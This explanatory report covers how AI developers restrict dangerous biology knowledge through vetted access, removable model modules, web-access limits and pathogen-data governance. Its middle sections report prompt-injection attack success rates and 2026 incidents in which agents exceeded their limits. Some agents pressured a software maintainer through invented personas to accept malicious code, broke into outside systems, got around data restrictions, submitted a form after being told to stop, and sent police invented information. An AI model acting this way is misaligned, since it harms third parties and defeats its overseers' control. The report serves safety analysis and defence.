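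OpenAI has two programmes for biology. One, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers its main models and is open to organisations. Applicants have to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research has to fit the institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who monitors access. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

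Much of this evidence comes from the applicant's own statements. OpenAI can ask for documents, and a false answer breaches the contract, but a contract is a weak deterrent to someone planning a biological attack. The requirements probably do more to stop a lone impostor than to stop a trusted employee who turns dangerous.

The second programme covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for the life sciences. It opened only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, they had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved people in secure environments. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now says that eligible organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements can request access, but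 that a subscription doesn't automatically grant it. Government and public-health teams have a separate route, which would suit an agency like the CDC.

Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, they differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is available only through trusted-access programmes. Mythos still has some limits on dual-use biology research. Vetted researchers can seek looser limits through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which IntuitionLabs describes as invite-only.

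Most biologists therefore still can't use Anthropic's best models for their work. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers a research plan to principal investigators at academic and non-profit institutions, but those who work in biology or chemistry are limited to the weaker Opus models. Anthropic is working with the US government to give life sciences professionals access to Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants. It doesn't say in that document what evidence they had to provide.

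Google DeepMind also vets users for access to advanced capabilities, The Irish Times reports, but the newspaper gives no details of who qualifies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on the protocols that pharmaceutical companies already use for dangerous material. This makes sense for large companies, which have security staff and years of records. A small lab in Nigeria may have neither, even if its work on Lassa fever is just as legitimate. Vetting also takes time, so in an outbreak it mainly helps agencies that applied beforehand.

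### Putting a subject in a removable part

Classifiers and vetting limit access to dangerous knowledge but leave it in the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues instead tried to store knowledge of each dangerous subject in its own part of the model, which the developer could switch off for most users. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company, and two are at Anthropic.

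Their method relies on gradient routing. In ordinary training, the algorithm computes a gradient for each batch of text, which lists how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. It then uses the gradient to adjust all the weights. With gradient routing, the algorithm can adjust only some of the weights, depending on the subject of the batch. This lets a developer decide in advance where the model will store most of what it learns about virology.

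Roland and colleagues call their version gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It changes the processing blocks that follow attention in each layer of the model:

1. The developer keeps one large block, the core, and adds a small module beside it for each restricted subject. In the main experiment, a module was a tenth as wide as the core.
2. Each batch of training text carries a label, such as "general" or "virology".
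3. On a general batch, the core runs and training adjusts it. One time in five, a randomly chosen module runs too and also changes, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.
4. On a virology batch, the core and the virology module both run. Training always adjusts the module, but adjusts the rest of the model only half the time. The other modules stay off and don't change.
5. When someone uses the finished model, the operator leaves the core on and switches on only the modules that person may use.

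With two subjects, a layer's output is:

output = core(h) + v × virology module(h) + c × cybersecurity module(h)

Here h is the list of numbers entering the layer, and v and c are each 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. A CDC scientist might get v = 1 and c = 0, while a member of the public might get 0 for both. With four modules, one trained model allows 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

Some virology still reaches the core in step 4. Blocking it completely would separate the subjects better, but the model would be worse at virology with the module on, because the core would never have learned to work with the module on that subject.

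### Measuring what a module removes

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio. They compare each model with an unrestricted one trained on all the text:

compute ratio = training the unrestricted model needs to reach the tested model's loss / training it needs to reach its own final loss

Suppose the unrestricted model's loss on virology papers falls to 2.1 after 60,000 training steps and to 2.0 when training ends at 100,000. If a model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.1, its compute ratio for virology is 60,000 / 100,000 = 0.6. The ideal ratio is 1 for subjects the user may access and 0 for the rest.

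Much of a virology paper is ordinary English, which a model can predict without any knowledge of viruses. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model has 60% of the knowledge in virology.

The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues treated four of the topics, including alien encounters and cultural traditions, as restricted. They trained models with 26 million weights and compared GRAM with separate models trained on filtered text, the standard for removing knowledge. They also tested an unlearning method and adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model, each trained on one topic. They then briefly fine-tuned each model on the topics it was supposed to lack.

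| Method | General stories | Allowed topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to the separate models in every column, while fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning. But a ratio of 0.77 means that little knowledge was removed. Rathi and Radford's 30-fold slowdown from filtering medical documents would be a ratio of about 0.03 on roughly the same scale. Stories about aliens share most of their words and plots with other stories, so the test was more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how much knowledge they can remove.

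The second test was more realistic. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, scientific papers and computer code. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Adapters did about as well with one subject at a time, but they generally got worse with all four switched on, while GRAM's performance held steady.

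GRAM had a clearer advantage when half the training text had no labels. The filtered models and the adapters treated unlabelled text as general, so they learned the restricted subjects from it. Their average ratio for removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, which ran and adjusted every module on unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues think that a module which already specialises in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers, though they haven't tested this explanation directly.

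No developer can label the whole web correctly, but missing labels are easier to handle than wrong ones. If a classifier marks a virology paper as general, GRAM's core trains on it as an ordinary model would. A developer might reduce the damage by treating every document with an uncertain label as unlabelled.

Larger models separated the subjects better. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping only virology switched on. As the models grew, both GRAM and filtering left them further behind the unrestricted model on the removed subjects, with little loss elsewhere. The researchers ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and GRAM's virology result at 5 billion weights didn't fit the pattern of the other results. They attribute this mismatch to their settings.

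The main experiment compared five versions of the model, one with no restricted subject and four with one restricted subject each. Filtering required five training runs and GRAM required only one, a fifth as much training. Adapters save the same amount, so the case for GRAM over adapters depends on combining subjects and coping with missing labels. Roland and colleagues warn that their tests favoured adapters, because each adapter had little text to learn from.

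### What a switched-off module protects

The recovery tests were short. In the experiments on real subjects, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million. Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped attacker could recover some of the removed ability, as with filtered models. Larger models resisted recovery better, but this is partly because the same half million tokens is a smaller fraction of a larger model's training.

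All the results measure how well a model predicts text. Nobody tested whether these models can plan an experiment or find a flaw in a program. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation. For instance, if raters reward good answers about viruses while the virology module is on, training might move some of that knowledge into the core, unless the developer routes those updates too.

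In some subjects, useful and dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate. A doctor treating hantavirus needs to know how the virus damages the lungs, and so does a researcher studying how to make it deadlier. If that knowledge is in the virology module, switching the module off takes it away from the doctor, but if it is in the core, everyone has it. A module is also less precise than a classifier, because it can't provide virology for one question and withhold it for the next unless other software decides when to switch it on.

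GRAM doesn't identify users either, so the developer still needs a vetting programme to decide who gets the virology module. But someone who gets past the public version's refusals can extract much less from it than they could under today's programmes. As with a filtered model, they could still supply the missing text in the prompt.

The module offers no protection against someone who steals the whole model, because they can change v from 0 to 1. Before an open-weight release, Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dangerous modules, which would give every user the same restricted model. If the developer then sent the virology module to approved laboratories, one of them might leak it, and anyone with a copy could add it back to the public model.

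## Should a deployed model be able to use the live web?

A developer can leave virology out of a model's training data, but a model with a search tool can still find a virology paper. Web access therefore needs its own limits, and the main question is whether the model can only read the web or also act on it. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant for this year's sales-tax threshold. If the assistant misreads the page, she gets a wrong number that she can check, but if she also lets it file her client's tax return, a mistake sends a false declaration to the government.

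The boundary between reading the web and acting on it is a little blurred. Software has to send a request to a server to read a page, and a search for a company's name plus "penalty for late filing" reveals something about that company. Opening some links also triggers an action, such as cancelling a subscription. An operator who wants a model only to read therefore has to restrict what it sends, too.

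### Five settings

| Setting | What the bookkeeper's assistant can do | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Answer from its weights and from files she supplies | Anything that changed after training, and links for checking an answer |
| Stored index | Search saved copies of web pages | Changes since the last copy, and pages behind a form or login |
| Approved sites only | Read the tax authority's live site and a few others | Useful sources that nobody put on the list |
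| Open reading | Read any public page | Control over what text enters the context |
| Open reading and acting | Log in, file the return, post messages, run code | The chance to catch every mistake before it affects someone else |

A stored index may still contain misleading or hostile pages, but the operator can inspect and delete them, and nothing the model does changes the original site. An approved list of sites works well for a narrow job such as sales tax but poorly for a general assistant, because nobody can list in advance the sites that millions of people will need. The list also protects less if strangers can post comments or reviews on an approved site.

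Operators can combine these settings. For example, the bookkeeper's assistant could read anything but wait for her approval before submitting a form. This works only if she reads what she approves. After approving 50 harmless forms in a day, she may not look closely at the next one.

### What search adds

Search helps most with facts that are rare or recent. SimpleQA is an OpenAI test of short factual questions, many of them obscure. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered about 38% correctly without search, while a version with web search, released in March 2025, answered 90%. Newer models can answer more of these questions without searching, so the gap has probably narrowed. But making a model larger doesn't help with facts that changed after its training ended, such as a new tax threshold.

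A search tool does little for a model that searches badly. In April 2025, OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find. GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it. Deep Research, an OpenAI system trained to keep searching and combine what it finds, scored 51.5%.

Search also lets users check an answer against the page it cites, though the page often doesn't support the answer. In an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four popular assistants and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of them. Developers have since updated all four products. Users can still catch a bad citation by opening the link, which they can't do when a model answers from its weights without citing a source.

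### Instructions hidden in a page

Every page a model reads is also an opportunity for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page and the model follows them. Post-training teaches models to treat a page's text as information, but if that training fails, whoever wrote the page can use any power the user gave the model. An assistant that can only read might give the bookkeeper a false threshold, while one that can send email might forward her client's accounts.

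Anthropic measured how often its browser agents obeyed instructions from an automated attacker that could adapt and try 100 times in each test environment. Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed in 8.0% of attacks without extra safeguards and 1.4% with the newest safeguards. The company says that even 1% is a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune.

Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can retry. The Decoder reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time and 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The lower observed rate suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, and that retrying helps mainly in the easier ones.

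Claude Opus 5 did far better in summer 2026. On a newer test, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, TechFeed reports that attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true failure rate of 2.3% would produce the same result about one time in 20.

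It is hard to say how other companies compare. A VentureBeat table covering safety documents up to May 2026 lists Anthropic results for four kinds of use, including browsing. It lists one OpenAI test, which covered connections to other services and used known attacks. It lists no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models.

A failure that is rare for one user can be common for the company serving all of them. As an illustration, suppose an agent reads 200 pages a day, one page in 10,000 is hostile, and the model obeys a hostile page 2% of the time:

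incidents per day = 200 × 1/10,000 × 0.02 = 0.0004

One agent would have an incident about once every seven years, but 10,000 agents would have four a day. If the model obeyed instructions on hostile pages only 0.2% of the time, the 10,000 agents would have one incident every two and a half days. An approved list on which only one page in 100,000 was hostile would have the same effect. Both measures together would reduce the rate to one incident every 25 days.

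The calculation assumes that agents encounter hostile pages at random, but attackers would put them where agents are likely to look, such as on a page about filing tax returns in the week before the deadline. How much an incident matters also depends on the setting. Four false tax thresholds a day would be a nuisance, but four stolen sets of accounts would be a serious problem.

### What agents did online in 2026

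Agents can also cause harm online without any attacker. On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

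The agents took 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none. The runs affected each other, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the Mythos 5 result should not be read as a 21% rate.

The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' protections against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to finish the task properly. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real. The case is good evidence that a capable agent can do this, but we can't use it to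 estimate how often an AI assistant used for bookkeeping would.

Anthropic's models have had web access that nobody meant to give them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test connected to the internet. A later review found a fourth case, from January, that had gone unnoticed until August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records to find the four cases.

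Milder cases from October are more relevant to ordinary use because they didn't all come from hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data, including on sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a form after being told to stop before that step. In another run, a model sent a police force a tip containing invented information, which was marked as spam.

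*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports similar cases at OpenAI. Agents asked to gather information found public material from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and, without being asked, posted it elsewhere online. Little harm followed because the material was already public. But the agents went beyond their task, so giving an agent no means to post is a stronger limit than telling it only to read.

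### Pauses and new limits

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately. Fortune (2026) reports that some training stopped for two weeks and that the largest planned runs remained on hold after that.

A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in training reached the live internet, though it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed this couldn't happen. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

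OpenAI resumed this training on October 1. It said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that it had removed live internet access from all frontier models during training. The models practise browsing and using applications in what OpenAI calls an "offline world" of saved pages. The company plans to keep the block until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

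Removing every outside connection is difficult. After July, OpenAI kept a few for services such as logging and password checking. Business Standard reports that when OpenAI later had its own agents look for weaknesses, they found flaws in almost every one of these services. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws or tightened the restrictions around them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that cybersecurity tests should run without internet access by default, and that staff should verify this before each test. Software now detects and blocks attempts to leave the test environment. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for workarounds. In October, it restricted live web access across all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable.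 It says its new blocking tools stopped all the October cases when it replayed them, but how the tools perform on new cases matters more.

AISI treated internet access as a normal part of its hacking tests, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Staff now have to justify giving a model internet access, and AISI is adding monitoring that can stop an action as it happens.

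These limits cover training and testing, and don't stop customers' assistants from browsing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that research differs from public use, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training. That is a fair reason for stricter rules in the laboratory. But a released model encounters many more websites than one being tested, and some of them belong to people trying to hijack it.

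Isolation also has drawbacks. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, on the stricter idea of cutting data centres off from the internet altogether. He said research teams would more or less have to move into the data centres, and he doubted the added security would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's stored web avoids most of that burden, but it isn't yet clear whether models that practise on saved pages will be as capable, or as careful, on live ones.

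### Access that can be withdrawn

Live access seems to make filtered training pointless, since a filtered model can look up what it lacks and use what it finds.

The usual reply is that an operator can log, limit or withdraw a model's access to search, but can't do the same with knowledge in its weights. The 2026 incidents support the claim about withdrawal. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, and OpenAI cut off its research models' internet tools and then restored access piece by piece. Nobody can remove a subject from a trained model as quickly or cleanly. An operator can also block one dangerous paper, or let a vetted laboratory search for it while refusing everyone else, without retraining the model.

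Logging is a weaker advantage of search. A company that runs its own model can record conversations whether or not the model searches, so it can log the use of an unfiltered model too. Search records do add information, since a request for a particular paper on viruses can be easier to interpret than a vaguely worded question. But a log protects people only if somebody examines it in time, and Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for months. Detailed records of what people look up also intrude on their privacy.

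Filtering training data and controlling searches therefore work better together than either does alone. Blocking a model's searches on virology achieves little if it has already learned the subject, but a model that hasn't must look the information up, which gives the operator a chance to refuse. This matters only for subjects dangerous enough to justify filtering. It is better to let the model search for ordinary facts such as a tax threshold.

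With an open-weight model, the advantage mostly disappears, because whoever downloads the model also chooses its search tool.

Withdrawing access also can't reverse what an agent has already done. AISI stopped its agents within an hour, but it still had to work with GitHub, the site hosting the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. An operator can reasonably let a model read first and review the logs later, but somebody has to approve actions such as filing a tax return or posting a message before the model takes them.

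## Who should decide what is withheld?

A hospital doctor might write a web page about an outbreak in her city, with measurements of how the virus mutates, the first patient's name, a full copy of a newspaper article, and a complaint that officials hid the early cases. A biosecurity expert might want the page kept out of AI training because of the danger, the patient because of privacy, the newspaper because of copyright, and the officials because they want political control. Nobody is the right judge of all four concerns.

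A public body with scientific advisers is suited to judging the danger, because this takes expertise and a mistake could harm people who had no part in the decision. It would have to ask whether the measurements would help an attacker more than they would help people developing treatments. The patient has the best claim to decide about her own name, though a court may have to intervene if the public has a good reason to know it. The newspaper can sell permission, so payment can settle its objection, and courts decide when the law requires permission.

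The officials shouldn't decide whether to withhold the complaint, because they benefit from its removal. One test for political control is whether they would remove the same passage if it embarrassed their rivals. But a developer that drops the whole page because of the measurements also removes the complaint, even if unintentionally.

### Restricting data at its source

*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes that governments limit access to some pathogen data before AI developers can train on it. The limits would cover only "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", as quoted in Newsmax. The paper is mainly about specialised models trained on genetic sequences, not chatbots.

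Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some guess and leave out viral data. Other people can then fine-tune the models on whatever remains online.

Restricting data at its source would make this much harder, because an attacker who couldn't download the data would have to steal it or produce it in a laboratory.

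Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a related paper with the same first and last authors, sort data into five levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
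| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatments | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance, with further security checks |

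In a secure environment, researchers run their code where the data is held and take away only results that have passed a check. They couldn't take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material.

Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary. They assume that measurements of what a mutation does are more dangerous than genetic sequences alone, but acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. The proposal covers only new data, so developers would still have to decide what to do about decades of published virology.

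### The case for open data

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues for leaving public data open in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*. It favours opt-outs for websites, transparency, and rules against harmful outputs, such as answers that reveal private information. It would also give legal protection to developers that respect opt-outs and filter out sensitive personal details.

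ITIF's best argument is that a model trained only on licensed text, such as journals and news archives, would struggle with dialects, informal language and niche technical subjects. It also notes that US organisations produced 40 notable models in 2025 and EU organisations only three, but the two also differ in investment and computing power, so this is weak evidence about the effect of data rules. A bigger problem for ITIF's case is that checks on outputs don't protect open-weight models.

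In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) argues that people should be free to read, analyse and build on any information they can lawfully access, with or without AI. He writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a commercial interest in this view, since the AI start-ups it invests in would pay less for training data. But that interest doesn't invalidate his argument about competition, that a licence fee Google could easily pay might be too expensive for a start-up.

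Perault also warns about private censorship. He cites a case in which a court refused to let the social media company X use its terms of service to stop Bright Data from collecting public posts. The court was concerned that X would otherwise control who could use data it didn't own. Perault accepts some limits. For example, he agrees that developers shouldn't bypass paywalls and that models shouldn't reproduce protected works.

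According to Perault, who opposes them, publishers who want control over AI training say AI is already reducing their traffic and giving them too little in return. Some have sued, claiming that training on their work without permission infringes copyright. They have a point that a model differs from a human reader, since a person who learns a recipe from a website may cook it for friends, but a chatbot can give it to millions of people who then never visit the site.

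Opt-outs also require writers to object themselves, and they don't cover copies on other sites. Under a consent rule, developers would have to ask first and leave out the writing if they got no answer. But nobody can track down the owners of billions of web pages, so developers would lose a lot of writing whose authors wouldn't have minded.

These arguments mostly concern copyright and privacy, and are compatible with restricting a few virus datasets. Perault defends learning from information that people can lawfully access. A government could restrict a dataset without violating that principle, but the principle doesn't establish what a government may restrict. Critics of state censorship therefore have reason to insist on narrow definitions and a right to appeal.

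### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, exempts many open-source developers from some paperwork but not from these two duties.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers also report the amount of text in one of three ranges, but the highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which covers both 15 trillion and 150 trillion. They don't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources.

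The summary reveals little about safety filtering. Developers must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, but the template doesn't cover their choices about data selection. Virology papers are usually legal, so a company could delete all of them or none without saying so publicly. EU officials can request technical documentation about training. A company that breaks the rules on summaries risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

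EU privacy law also gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. ITIF reports that some regulators think this right may apply to models trained on scraped data, though it is unclear how a developer would comply once the information is in the weights.

The United States has no broad federal law on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, updated on November 16, 2026. A July 2026 policy restricts dangerous virus research but doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain foreign countries. Another policy, released on November 5, requires federally funded biologists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen customers and orders. Neither policy specifies what AI developers must leave out of training. California requires developers of generative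 AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, but ITIF describes the summary as high-level.

Pannu (2025) went further, asking Congress to have the White House science office draw up controls on biological data. A bill introduced in June 2026 would mainly widen access to such data. According to Clarksville Now's *Van Epps, Auchincloss and Young launch effort to create biological data resource*, the bill would create a government hub for the data, with safeguards that depend on how sensitive each dataset is.

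China restricts training data for political reasons too. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to use training data from lawful sources. A 2024 technical document from a national standards committee instructs developers to reject a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, which includes incitement to subvert state power. Companies choose their sources and build their own filters, but the state defines what is forbidden. The technology doesn't prevent a safety filter from becoming a political one, because a classifier that can find virology papers can also be trained to find criticism of a government.

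### What companies decide and disclose

AI companies make most decisions about safety filtering because US and EU rules don't specify which dangerous subjects to remove. Companies also hold the training data and can act faster than legislators. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that AI companies in the United States consult federal officials about risks voluntarily.

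A company isn't a neutral judge, though. It loses customers if it filters so much that its product gets worse, but most of the harm falls on other people if it filters too little and somebody uses the model in an attack. It may also remove harmless but controversial material to avoid bad publicity.

The EU's rules have slowly produced more disclosure. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five public summaries of training content by January 12, 2026, and none from the major developers. When enforcement began in August, AI Accountability Lab, which includes two of those researchers, had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its staff found some of the summaries, including Google's and Anthropic's, almost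 by accident. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now covers 80 summaries, but still finds vague and incomplete information.

Even a complete summary of the training data wouldn't let an outsider check a safety filter, because it might list a scientific journal's website without showing whether the developer deleted the journal's virology papers. Testing the finished model doesn't settle whether the filter worked either. If the model can't answer a question about viruses, the filter may have worked, or the model may be bad at biology. If it refuses, the knowledge may still be in the weights. Researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model and measure how quickly the knowledge returns, but with a closed model they depend on the company's cooperation.

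An independent auditor could examine a random sample of the documents a filter removed, in confidence, and publish the error rate. Publishing everything the filter removed would show attackers what to read. If 800 of 1,000 sampled documents turned out to be harmless, the public would learn that the filter's precision was about 20% without seeing any of them. The auditor would also have to sample the documents the filter kept, to estimate how much dangerous material it missed.

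### A new virus dataset

Suppose a university laboratory in Boston plans to measure how thousands of mutations in a bat coronavirus affect its ability to infect human cells and evade antibodies. Under the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, the lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, and a committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would set the rules, because the main US funder of such research shouldn't also regulate it.

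The measurements would probably belong at level 3, or at level 4 if they identified variants more dangerous than known natural ones. Anonymous users, including students and independent researchers, would lose access. AI developers would need approval to train on the data and would have to do so inside the secure environment. Vaccine researchers could still use it, but applying would take time and money. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress pay to build the environment and that usage fees support its running costs. A small laboratory in Nigeria might struggle to afford those fees, so fair access would probably require free places. The *Science* paper also says that governments shouldn't exclude researchers from poorer countries.

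The Boston laboratory could appeal against the classification to an independent body, and other scientists could appeal if they were refused access. Appeals matter because committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or intended to block unpopular research. Publishing the reasons for each decision, without the sensitive details, would also help outsiders notice political interference.

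The proposal calls for regular reviews of the rules but sets no expiry date for restrictions on individual datasets. A fairer procedure would end each restriction after, say, two years unless the Board gave a reason to renew it. Otherwise, the Boston data could stay restricted only because nobody had asked for its release.

An outbreak would be the hardest test for a panel. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, and vaccine developers were using early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. One solution is to release the data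 automatically once health authorities confirm that a new virus is spreading between people, and let the panel review the release afterwards. This would be faster, but nobody could take the data back if the panel disagreed.

The restriction would also lose most of its value if a laboratory abroad published equivalent measurements. Attackers could use the foreign data, while researchers in Boston would still have to apply for access to their own. The Board should then review the case immediately and lift the restriction unless the Boston data added something dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. According to Lawfare's *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, the United States could still achieve a lot by acting first, because it generates most of the data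 at the higher levels.
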